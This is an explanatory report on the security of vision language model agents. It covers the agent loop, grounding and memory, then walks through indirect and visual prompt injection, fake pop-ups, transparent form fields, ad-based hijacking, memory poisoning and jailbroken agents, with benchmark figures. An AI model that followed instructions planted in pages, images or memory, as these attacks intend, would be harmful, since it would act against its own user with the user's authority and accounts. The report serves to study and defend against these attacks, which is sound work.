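# Security of vision language model agents that see, remember and use tools

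## What is a vision language model agent, and how does it see, remember and act?

A vision language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. A VLM agent is a VLM running in a loop. Software gives the model an image of its surroundings, such as a computer screen or a camera frame. The model writes an action, and the software performs it and shows the model the result. The loop repeats until the task ends. These agents shop on websites, fill in forms, operate desktop programs and steer robots. Most keep some information between steps, and many keep it between sessions. Many can also run commands or send messages as well as click.

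Millions of people now use these agents. Meta says more than 10 million people in the US and Canada have accounts for Muse, its personal agent (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Muse runs its own browser, books travel and pays at checkouts, and about a quarter of those people use it on any given day (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) reports that more than 3 million developers a week use Codex, a coding agent that gained the ability to operate its user's computer in April. Google added computer use to its Gemini app for the Mac in November (Deutscher, 2026, *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app*). The security company HUMAN measured 2.6 times as many agent requests in October as in September on the websites it protects. Of October's requests, 85% went to product and search pages and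 1.9% reached a checkout, so on those sites at least, agents mostly look things up.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. To process an image, a VLM usually starts with a vision encoder, which divides the image into square patches that do not overlap and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The encoder then adjusts each list using all the others, so that it also carries information about the surrounding scene. A second component, the projector, converts the results into the format the language model uses for words, producing lists called visual tokens. Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes these steps, and *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a compact account of what each component does.

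In many VLMs, the visual tokens z₁, …, zₘ then join the text tokens t₁, t₂, … in one sequence. The model produces its reply one token at a time, each time estimating p(tᵢ | z₁, …, zₘ, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), the probability of the next token given the picture and all the text so far.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a configuration of Google's Gemma 3 in which the encoder cuts an 896 × 896-pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. The encoder then averages neighbouring patches down to a 16 × 16 grid, leaving 256 visual tokens. Each token covers 56 × 56 pixels, enough to hold several words of small print. Agents that work on screens need finer detail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts one visual token for every 28 × 28 pixels, so a 1,280 × 800 screenshot takes up 46 × 29 = 1,334 tokens. OpenAI's *Image input token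 and cost calculator* divides a 1,024 × 1,024 image into 1,024 patches, or one for every 32 × 32 pixels.

The language model receives both a sentence in a screenshot and a sentence from the user as numbers in its input. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) notes that a model often has no reliable way to distinguish instructions in that input from material it is only meant to read.

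### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for Claude's control of a desktop, gives a small example of a whole turn. A user types "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop." The developer's software sends this sentence to the model with a list of actions the model may request. The model first requests a screenshot to see what is on the screen. The software takes the screenshot, which is the observation, and sends it back to the model.

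The model now reasons about the screenshot and outputs a sentence saying that it will open the web browser, followed by a request in a fixed format. The request contains the action's name, left click, and the coordinates (512, 742), measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. Nothing on the computer has changed yet, because the proposed action is still only text.

Next the software parses the request by reading the name and coordinates from the model's output and matching them to an operation it can perform. A careful developer adds a permission check here. *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), treats parsing and permission checking as the two jobs of a gatekeeper between the model's plans and the outside world. The software then clicks with the real mouse pointer, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model to begin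 the next turn. The loop stops when the model replies without requesting an action, or when it reaches the developer's turn limit (ten in Anthropic's sample code).

An agent often takes several actions in one turn. Claude, for example, can request a click on a search box, some typing and a screenshot together, and the software runs them in order and stops at the first failure. Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm risky actions to ask before each action in the batch, because otherwise a single turn can complete a purchase or deletion that takes several steps. It also reports that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests prompting it to inspect a screenshot after every step.

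The actions in this example are tools. A tool is a function in the surrounding software that the model can call by name, with inputs of a stated type. The model receives a description of the tool and produces a request, then the software runs the function and returns the result as text or an image. Claude's computer use tool has 17 such functions, including dragging, scrolling, pressing a key and zooming in on part of the screen to read small text. Developers usually pair it with two more powerful tools, one for editing files and one for running commands in a shell, a text interface through which a program can do almost anything its account allows. A tool runs with the permissions of the software that executes it, no matter who originated the request. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own authority.

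### What different agents observe and do

The loop is much the same across agents, but the observations and actions vary a good deal. Research on web agents separates two types, which *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines by their inputs. A computer-use agent receives only a screenshot and picks screen coordinates. A browser-use agent receives a screenshot of a web page and a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and text boxes, and can pick an item by number.

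| Agent | What it observes | How it chooses a target | What it can typically do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use agent | Screenshots of a desktop | Screen coordinates | Use mouse and keyboard in any program on the machine |
| Browser-use agent | Screenshots of a web page and a list of its elements | Element number, or coordinates where the list has gaps | Open addresses, click, fill in forms, switch tabs |
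| Phone agent | Screenshots of a phone, in some designs with an element list | Coordinates or element number | Tap, swipe, type, move between apps |
| Robot | Camera frames, in some designs with depth or other sensor data | A direction, place or object in the scene | Move and turn; with an arm, grasp objects |

These categories describe the interface more than the model. *LLaDA-UI* (2026) presents a single agent for web, mobile and desktop screens. The agent takes screenshots alternating with text about the task and the steps so far, and outputs reasoning followed by an executable action. A phone agent could in principle operate a desktop if software turned its taps into clicks.

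*FutureNav* (2026) applies the same pattern to robots that follow spoken or written directions through a building. It reserves places in its text input for pictures and fills them with visual tokens from the current and earlier camera frames. It also adds features from a second encoder that tracks spatial layout, because flat pictures are a poor guide to where the walls are. The output is again text that stands for actions, in this case movements.

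### Finding the right place on the screen

Grounding is the step that links an intended action, such as "open the getting-started page", to a particular place or element, because the intention alone does not specify what to click. *GroundingPI* (2026) describes a model built for this step. The model is given an instruction and asked to point to the element to click, and it answers with a position in the image.

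A click at chosen pixel coordinates can miss its target if the page shifts or the screenshot has been resized. If a banner loads at the top of a page and pushes everything down, coordinates chosen a second earlier now point to something else. Models accept images only up to a certain size, so software often shrinks a screenshot first and must then enlarge the model's coordinates by the same factor. On a display twice as wide and twice as high as the shrunken screenshot, a click that the model places at (640, 60) belongs at (1,280, 120); without the correction, the pointer lands too far up and to the left. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* calls click accuracy the foundation of any such system and recommends that developers shrink screenshots themselves so that they control the scaling factor.

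A browser offers another way to identify what to click. When it loads a page, it builds the document object model (DOM), a tree of everything on the page, from the underlying code. It also derives a shorter accessibility tree, which records each element's role and label for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes how software gives this shorter tree to the model as text. One line might contain the word "link", the label "Getting started" and the reference number ref_2. To open that page, the model asks for a click on ref_2, and the software looks up the matching element.

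References still work after the layout shifts, but they stop working once the page navigates elsewhere or its structure changes substantially. The software should then return an error so that the model reads the page again. Drawings, embedded video, remote desktops and content from other sites often have no useful entry in the tree, so the model falls back on the screenshot and coordinates for those. A browser-use agent may therefore work from both a screenshot and a list of page elements, and both can be incomplete. In the agents that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues studied, each list entry held a number, a role and a label, but not the address a link led to.

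### What an agent keeps

The simplest kind of state is the context window, the full set of tokens the model processes in one call. The model retains nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Vision* explains that the software resends the whole conversation each time, including old screenshots. An image from the third turn is still part of the input on the thirtieth, unless the software removes it. Resending images gets expensive. Fifty screenshots of 1,334 tokens each add almost 67,000 tokens to a call, so developers commonly drop old images or replace early turns with a summary.

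Summaries and notes are a second kind of state, which the agent or its software writes down for later use. A note may record a user's preferences, the progress of a long task or a lesson from a failed attempt. In OpenClaw, an agent framework that Xu and Chen use as their case study, the software assembles the model's instructions at run time from a list of tools, descriptions of skills, session information and files in the agent's workspace. Text saved in one of those workspace files can reach the model in a later session, when the web page or email it came from may no longer be in the context.

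Some agents accumulate more information than fits in a prompt, so they keep it in a database called a retrieval store. At each step, the software searches the store for items resembling the current situation by comparing lists of numbers called embeddings, and copies only the best matches into the context. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call the context window short-term memory and the store long-term memory. Notes and retrieval stores together make up an agent's persistent memory, and memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into it.

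The last kind is stored outside the agent, in logged-in accounts, browser cookies, files, sent messages and half-filled shopping baskets. Playwright, a widely used browser automation tool, keeps logins and cookies between an agent's sessions by default, so an agent can start a new session with an empty context and no notes and still be signed in to its user's email. Deleting the conversation does not sign the agent out. For tasks that require a login, Anthropic advises using a separate account with few privileges and having a person confirm changes to the account.

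### The vocabulary of attacks

An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can influence a system. An agent's attack surface includes the pages and pictures it observes, the memory it retrieves and the results its tools return.

Researchers discuss prompt injection more than any other attack. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read during its task, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool, and the agent obeys them even though they did not come from its user. Anthropic warns developers that this can happen with Claude, including through instructions inside images. When the planted instructions reach the agent through an image, such as a screenshot containing a pop-up, the attack is called visual prompt injection.

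An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed so that the model responds in a way the attacker chose. The image need not contain any readable instruction. For example, a photograph in a shop listing might look unchanged to a customer while its visual tokens make the agent more likely to choose that listing.

How the attacker computes such a change depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, especially its gradients, which show how the output would shift if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, but can also compute the change on a surrogate, a similar model whose internals are public, and hope that it works on the target.

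An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises to beat a particular defence or agent. The term doesn't imply any particular level of access. In the experiment by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, the adaptive attacker knew which inputs a defence examined and what rules it used to decide, but had no access to its weights or gradients. The attacker could try a pop-up on the defended agent, read the response and rewrite the pop-up, for up to ten rounds. The non-adaptive attacker had one fixed pop-up and no knowledge of the defence.

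Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate depends on what counts as success. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues count three events separately: the agent arrives at the attacker's page, it interacts with that page, and it completes the harmful act, such as typing into a fake login form or requesting a malicious file. If 60 of 100 agents click through to the page and 20 of them type something into the form, the success rate is 60% by the first measure and 20% by the last. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated over attempts or scenarios. If an attacker tries ten versions of a pop-up on every test page, and exactly one version works on each, the attack has succeeded in 10% of attempts and on 100% of pages.

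## Why is an agent harder to secure than a model that answers once?

When an attacker tricks a model that answers one question, the damage usually ends with a bad answer, because a person still has to read it and decide what to do. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's loop removes that stopping point, since a manipulated decision can change stored information or call a tool, and the agent later observes the result and acts on it. Several features of the loop contribute to this problem, and each would remain if developers fixed the others.

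### Strangers write much of the input, and it shares a channel with the user's orders

A user's request may be ten words long, while a single screenshot of a shopping site takes up more than a thousand tokens, and almost nothing in it comes from the user. Sellers write the titles and upload the photos, customers write the reviews, and advertisers fill the banners. Any of them can write instructions for the agent, and some already do. Google searched for instructions aimed at AI systems in Common Crawl, a public archive with two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. It found website owners trying to make AI assistants promote their business, along with pranks and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were crude. Google looked for known phrases in page text, so it would have missed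 words inside images.

Hostile text is dangerous partly because a model can treat it as an instruction. Database software can guarantee that data is never run as a command. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into an ordinary form field, and a carelessly written program pastes them into its own query. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command and the form data separate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. Nothing in next-token prediction enforces a difference between instructions and data.

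Developers can put outside text between special markers, label it as untrusted and train models to give it less weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers and labels as useful but not a hard security boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reports that persistent attackers have consistently got around them. Marking is harder with images. Software can wrap a web page's text in markers, but a screenshot combines the browser's buttons, an online shop's layout and a stranger's photo in one image, so the software would first have to work out which pixels came from which source.

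*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention of attacks is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same mathematical space with nothing enforcing their separation. The proof doesn't establish how rare successful attacks could become, and it might not apply to a model with a different architecture.

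Separation would not be a complete defence, because agents often have to act on what other people write. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores such claims will block honest refunds, but believing them all would mean paying dishonest ones too. They tested two commercial-style injection detectors on 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to act. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The emails contained none of the phrases that the detectors look for, and an email alone cannot show what its recipient has authorised.

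### Small risks add up over many exposures

A model that answers one question about one uploaded picture gives the picture's maker one chance. An agent that opens 20 listings a day passes 100 in five days. Suppose that every listing carries an attack and that each attack succeeds with probability p. The agent resists one attack with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it resists n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

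1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, the risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th exposure. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the risk over 100 exposures to about 10%, but over 1,000 exposures it is again about 63%.

Repeated attacks may not succeed or fail independently of each other. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that they nearly did for one small open model. But in benchmark figures that Schneier quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker's success rate grew more slowly than it would if attempts were independent. Going from one attempt to 15 raised it from 0.2% to 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 and from 3.1% to 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, while independent attempts would have raised it to about 3% and 38%.

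The formula also assumes that p stays fixed, which is reasonable when an agent meets many unrelated attacks. An attacker who can watch the agent fail and try again will raise p. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured this with seven agents on 1,024 browsing tasks. The original planted instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on 31% to 95%.

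### The agent holds its user's authority and keeps its mistakes

A customer's agent can often log in to the customer's email or charge the customer's card, which a seller cannot do. If the agent follows a seller's instructions, it becomes a confused deputy, using the customer's access on the seller's behalf. David C thinks the label fits language models unusually well, because developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but a model remains "inherently confusable". In the worst case, giving such an agent a tool amounts to giving the tool to the attacker. Anthropic similarly warns that any attacker who gains influence over a browser agent can exploit its wide range of actions.

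Some of these actions cannot be undone, such as typing a password into a stranger's form, whereas a person can discard a misleading answer. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) call one of the resulting failures "irreversible tool chains" in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*. Research has paid little attention to agents' actions. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers and found that 66% concerned what agents take in, such as injected prompts and altered images, while 4.7% concerned their actions. Those percentages reflect what researchers chose to study, so they are weak evidence of how often either kind of failure happens.

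Persistent memory can also carry a mistake into later sessions.

### A shopping agent goes wrong over a week

In a hypothetical case, Ana asks her agent on Monday to compare desk lamps but not buy anything. One seller has put small print in the corner of a product photo. The text is worded to look like a record from Ana's account and names the seller's shop as her regular supplier. When the agent takes a screenshot, the model receives the small print as visual tokens along with the rest of the page.

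The agent's comparison of the lamps is sensible. A single-turn model shown the same photo would have stopped after making the comparison. At worst, it would have given Ana a slanted recommendation, which she could have ignored.

At the end of each task, Ana's agent also saves what it has learned about her preferences. This time it writes that she usually buys from that shop, without recording that the information came from a photo. A single-turn model would have had nowhere to save the note, so the next conversation would have started without it.

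A week later, Ana asks for more printer ink, "the usual kind". The lamp page is no longer in the agent's context, but the software searches the agent's memory for anything relevant to Ana's shopping habits, finds the note and copies it into the context. The agent goes to the seller's shop, picks a cartridge at nearly twice the price Ana normally pays, and checks out with her saved card. A model that answers once could only have suggested the shop, even if it had the note. Ana would have had to visit the shop herself, and she would probably have noticed the price.

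An attack through an agent's memory can span two sessions that each look normal on their own. In the first, the agent reads a listing and saves a preference, and in the second it consults that preference and buys ink. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how researchers demonstrated the same pattern on ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious document or website could plant an instruction in the app's memory, and the app would then send the user's later conversations to an attacker's server.

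### The same model inside and outside an agent

If the argument so far is right, putting a model into an agent makes it less safe, even when the model itself is unchanged. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested part of this claim in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, ten harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email or harassing someone on Instagram. Before the requests, they placed a jailbreak, a passage meant to talk the model out of its safety rules. They then added the parts of OpenHands, an open-source agent, one by one and ran every request three times in each configuration. Human raters sorted the 30 results from each configuration into five levels, from an immediate refusal to a completed harmful task.

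| Configuration | Clear refusals | Complete harmful plans | Completed harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 0% | Could not act |
| With the user's goal in the system prompt | 93.3% | 6.7% | Could not act |
| With actions generated step by step as well | 73.3% | 26.7% | Could not act |
| Full agent, with a running record of pages and actions | 53.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Full agent on real websites | 10.0% | 30.0% | 3.3% |

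The system prompt holds the developer's instructions, which models are trained to give more weight than a user's message. OpenHands copies the user's goal into the system prompt, so a harmful request gets the same weight as the developer's instructions. OpenHands also paraphrases the goal first, which can make it sound milder. Turning this off raised clear refusals by 13.3 points. Generating actions one at a time weakened safety more than planning them all in advance. Chiang and colleagues suspect that each small step looks harmless out of context, but the experiment did not test this directly. Giving the model a list of permitted actions had no effect when the goal stayed in the user's message.

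Each run is worth 3.3 points, so the first drop in the table is only two runs out of 30. The larger drops are harder to dismiss as chance, and later work on other agents found a similar pattern. *Breaking the Code* (2025) compared models inside and outside coding agents and found that a model would often refuse at first, then reverse its refusal after the agent's software sent a routine prompt to continue. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) attributes the general pattern to competition between finishing the task and refusing it, and to a refusal signal that weakens as the context grows.

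A bigger reservation is that the user made the harmful requests in this experiment, whereas a stranger did in Ana's case, so the results may not carry over. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that three widely used agent frameworks, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, resisted instructions planted by third parties better than harmful requests from users, by more than 20 percentage points. DTap does support the broader conclusion that the software around the model matters. For most of the agents it tested, that software affected robustness more than the choice of model did. Attacks through tools succeeded 21.1% of the time against OpenClaw and 63.4% against Google's agent development kit.

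How often injection attacks succeed also depends on the agent's setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. The two settings differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the agent's use of screenshots alone.

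### Sorting threats by component and by delay

Ana's case is hard to classify with the usual labels. "Prompt injection" describes the photo but not the saved note, and it doesn't indicate when the harm will appear. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes a grid that classifies attacks by which component they affect and how long the harm takes to appear.

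The component axis has seven layers. From the bottom up, they are the model, its reasoning and planning, its memory, its tools, coordination with other agents, the wider supply of installed software, and governance, which covers the logs and oversight that allow someone to trace harm to its cause. The delay axis has four classes, based on the time between planting an attack and the resulting harm. Chu sorted 116 papers into the grid, some in more than one place, for a total of 144 entries.

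| Class | Delay between planting and harm | Example with a shopping agent | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None; both happen in one call to the model | A photo makes the agent click a seller's link immediately | 63 |
| T2 | Within one session | A false delivery rule skews a choice ten pages later | 42 |
| T3 | Across sessions, through memory | A saved note causes a bad purchase next week | 21 |
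| T4 | Not limited by sessions | Someone trains a hidden trigger into the model, or its behaviour drifts slowly | 18 |

The attack on Ana's agent passes through two layers. It starts in the tool layer, where Chu puts instructions planted in tool results, because a screenshot is a tool result. The note belongs to the memory layer, and the purchase to the tool layer. If the seller had used an adversarial perturbation instead of small print, the attack would have started in the model layer. Chu argues that a defence that examines only one layer's data cannot detect an attack whose malicious content exists only in another. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice because a filter on incoming web pages will do nothing about a false note already in memory.

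Chu also traces every attack in the tool layer to one cause, "principal trust inversion". An agent should trust its developer most, then the company running it, then its user, and the outside environment least. But most agents feed tool results back to the model without marking them as less trusted, and the model treats them as authoritative.

The grid is most useful for showing where evidence is thin. Nearly three quarters of the entries concern harm within a single session, and none of the benchmarks Chu surveyed tests the two slower classes. Chu judges that the neglected areas contain the most severe threats, but nobody has measured severity across the grid. One person sorted all the entries, and Chu claims accuracy no better than plus or minus one for any individual count.

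### A longer chain also gives an attack more places to fail

Ana's seller needed four things to happen: the agent had to believe the small print, save it, retrieve it for an unrelated purchase and pay without asking. If each happened half the time, the attack would work once in 16 tries. An attack is also less likely to work when the instruction is planted deeper in a task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) varied where the instruction appeared in 20 scenarios and found that the odds of success fell about threefold for each turn of delay, up to the third, mostly because the agent had finished before reaching it.

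Some agents also resist attacks on their actions better than attacks on their answers. In *BrowseSafe++*, the revised attacks changed Claude Sonnet 5's answer on 41% of the relevant tasks but got it to change something in an application on only 8%. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 81% and 29%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 showed little difference, at 97% and 91%.

Every action gives the defender a chance to intervene. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted and checking each request just before it reaches a file, a command, the network or persistent memory. If the software blocks a forbidden action before it runs, the attacker achieves nothing, even if the model was completely fooled. Ana's software could have refused to save preferences from a session spent reading strangers' listings, or shown her the ink's price before paying. David C adds that attackers usually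 need to refine their methods, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal them early.

Some of these advantages may shrink. Attacks that fail because the agent never reaches them will fail less often as agents take on longer tasks. Complicated web pages may also offer less protection. On real websites in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the agent refused less but completed only one harmful task in 30 because the pages were too complicated for it. Repeated exposure also helps the attacker. If an attack succeeds one time in 16, eleven independent exposures give it an about even chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders also cannot rely on the model to show doubt before it complies. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026), an agent built on a small open model expressed clear resistance before complying in only 6.2% of cases.

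The risk depends heavily on what an agent's last step can do. Discussing an assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that training has made injection much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where those attempts failed.

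## How do words and fake controls on a screen redirect an agent?

An attacker who plants words on a page cannot press its buttons, so the attack works only if the model treats those words as a fact about the page or a step in its task when deciding what to do next. For example, in *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built working copies of the discussion site Reddit and the software development site GitLab, and let the attacker write posts and comments but change nothing else.

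A user asked an agent running on GPT-4o to upvote a Reddit post. The attacker had written that the upvote function had moved and supplied a link. This claim appeared in the model's reasoning as an observation, and the agent clicked the link, which opened the user's real account settings. The attacker had also put an instruction after a # sign at the end of the link's URL. Web servers ignore that part, but the agent's software included the full URL in the model's input at every step. The model's stated objective then became changing the account's email address. The agent typed in the attacker's email address, saved the change and stopped.

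Anyone who receives an account's email can usually reset its password, so this one change could give the attacker control of the whole account. Every click was one the user had the right to make, and the attacker did not break into the site or run any code.

### What a screenshot leaves out

The code behind a web page holds a lot of information about where the page's parts came from, but a screenshot keeps none of it. In the code, a comment sits inside the comment section. An advertisement usually loads from another company's server into its own frame, which lets the browser stop the advertisement's code from reading the rest of the page.

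An agent that works from pixels has only visual conventions, such as a username above a comment or a small "Sponsored" label, to tell who produced what is on the screen. Anyone who can upload a picture can imitate those conventions, or draw a convincing system warning or close button. In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that these agents cannot reliably separate an app's own controls from what its users have posted.

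A browser-use agent's list of page elements doesn't show which controls are fake, because whoever created an element also wrote its label. An advertiser's fake "Close" button appears in the list with that same label.

### Pop-ups and transparent form fields in 2024

In an early experiment, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) added fake pop-ups to the screens of agents built on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which it appeared. Nothing happened after a click, so the experiment measured distraction more than harm.

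By default, the pop-up's headline was a short version of the user's request, which a real attacker would rarely know. Zhang, Yu and Yang also tried a fake virus alert and a headline based on a guess at the request. They used GPT-4 Turbo for the desktop tasks below and GPT-4o for the web tasks.

| Headline | Desktop, screenshot only | Desktop, screenshot and element list | Web, screenshot and element list |
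|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Fake virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Guess at the request | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |

On the agent that saw only screenshots, the virus alert worked almost as well as the user's own request. The other two agents, which also received the alert as text in their element lists, clicked it far less often. Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that safety training made the models resist those words as text but not in an image, although they did not test this separately.

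Marking the pop-up as an advertisement lowered the screenshot agent's click rate from 93.3% to 66.5%. The agent's weak grounding gave more protection. The default pop-up included its own screen coordinates, and when the instruction was only to click "here", the click rate fell to 11.3% because the model struggled to work out where the pop-up was.

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) instead attacked the choice of form field. The target, an agent called SeeAct, planned each action in two stages. First the model looked at a screenshot and described the next action in words, such as typing the recipient's name into the name field. Then it also received the page's code and matched the description to an element.

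The attacker copied the real field, made the copy fully transparent, and gave it a screen-reader label marking it as the right place to enter the name. The first stage went normally because the screenshot looked normal. In the second stage, the model found two matching fields and often chose the copy. A script sent off whatever the agent typed and then deleted the copy, so the agent carried on with its task. With the copy just above the real field, the attack worked in 70% of 177 test steps with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI VLM.

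Stealing the user's entire request was harder. With a transparent field it failed every time, because the agent planned from the screenshot alone and nothing in the screenshot suggested typing more than a name. When Liao and colleagues raised the opacity of the planted text to 20%, making it faintly visible, the text started to affect the plan and the success rate reached 16%. The attack never extracted the full request from the two other models they tested, which they attribute to those models being worse at reading text in images and at following instructions.

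### Who can put the words there?

Evtimov and colleagues object that many such experiments give the attacker too much power. Someone who controls the form on a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers from every visitor without fooling an agent. Liao and colleagues assume that kind of attacker, either a dishonest web developer or someone who has tampered with a code library that the site uses. They can partly answer the objection, because a user's full request to an agent never appears on the page, so ordinary data theft cannot reach it. But stealing the request was the harder goal, with a 16% success rate.

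Advertising lets a stranger legitimately place content on someone else's page. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limited the attacker to text, images and a link, with no code and no knowledge of the agent or its task. The advertisement carried a notice that it was blocking content the task required, with a link to close it that opened the advertiser's page instead. Almost any task requires seeing the page, so this notice avoids the problem that the 2024 pop-ups had when the attacker didn't know the user's request.

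On web tasks, agents using GPT-4o clicked the advertisement 73% to 94% of the time and agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet 38% to 67%, depending on what they observed. Adding a screenshot to the page's text raised the click rate for all three models in that test. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 31% to 67%. Agents that saw only screenshots of a desktop browser clicked the advertisement 80% of the time with GPT-4o and 47% with Claude 3.7, even though it supplied no coordinates. UI-TARS, a model trained specifically to operate screens, clicked 22% of the time.

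Most agents still completed about as many of their users' tasks as they did without the advertisement, so a user who checked only the final result would probably have noticed nothing. Wang and colleagues measured the attack only up to the click, reasoning that the attacker controls everything on the page that opens next. They did not measure whether an agent then does what the attacker wants.

### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

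WASP measured how often agents start to follow an attacker's instructions and how often they finish what the attacker wanted. It combines 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a GitLab project or adding the attacker as its owner, with simple user tasks, for 84 cases per agent. An AI judge decided whether the agent had started to follow the attacker, and a program inspected the site afterwards to check whether the agent had finished. Depending on the model and settings, agents started in between 17% and 86% of cases but finished in at most 17%.

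*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gap. Its 306 test pages imitate Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. The attacker's instructions appear in pop-ups, chat messages or emails, and many direct the agent to find a private file and send it somewhere. Three AI models judged whether the agent had tried to follow the instructions and whether it had succeeded. Their majority verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for successes.

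| Test | Agent | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | OpenAI o1, page text only | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| WASP | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| WASP | GPT-4o, screenshots and element list | 22.6% | 1.2% |
| VPI-Bench, Booking.com | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use | 59.4% | 36.7% |
| VPI-Bench, Messenger | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use | 53.9% | 51.3% |
| VPI-Bench, email | GPT-5, browser-use | 56.7% | 50.0% |
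| VPI-Bench, Amazon | GPT-5, browser-use | 100% | 96.5% |

On the imitation Booking.com, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started the attacker's task about as often as in WASP but finished it ten times as often. So the gap between starting and finishing depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. Many of WASP's goals require several correct steps through a site's settings, and the agents of early 2025 were bad at that even when nobody was attacking them. The best agent in the study completed 21% of ordinary GitLab and Reddit tasks, and a Claude agent working from screenshots completed 2%. Hijacked agents often clicked on something irrelevant or returned to the user's request, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence".

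That protection weakens as agents improve. In WASP, o1 did best on the ordinary tasks and also completed the most attacks. But a capable agent can still resist. In the *BrowseSafe++* experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 usually resisted when attackers tried to make it change something in an application.

Differences between agents in VPI-Bench are harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 attempted the attacker's task on every Amazon page as a browser-use agent, but on only 47.8% as a computer-use agent. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the extra defences that Anthropic builds into its computer-use system. But on Messenger, the computer-use agent attempted the task more often, at 59.0% compared with 23.3% for the browser-use agent. The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases.

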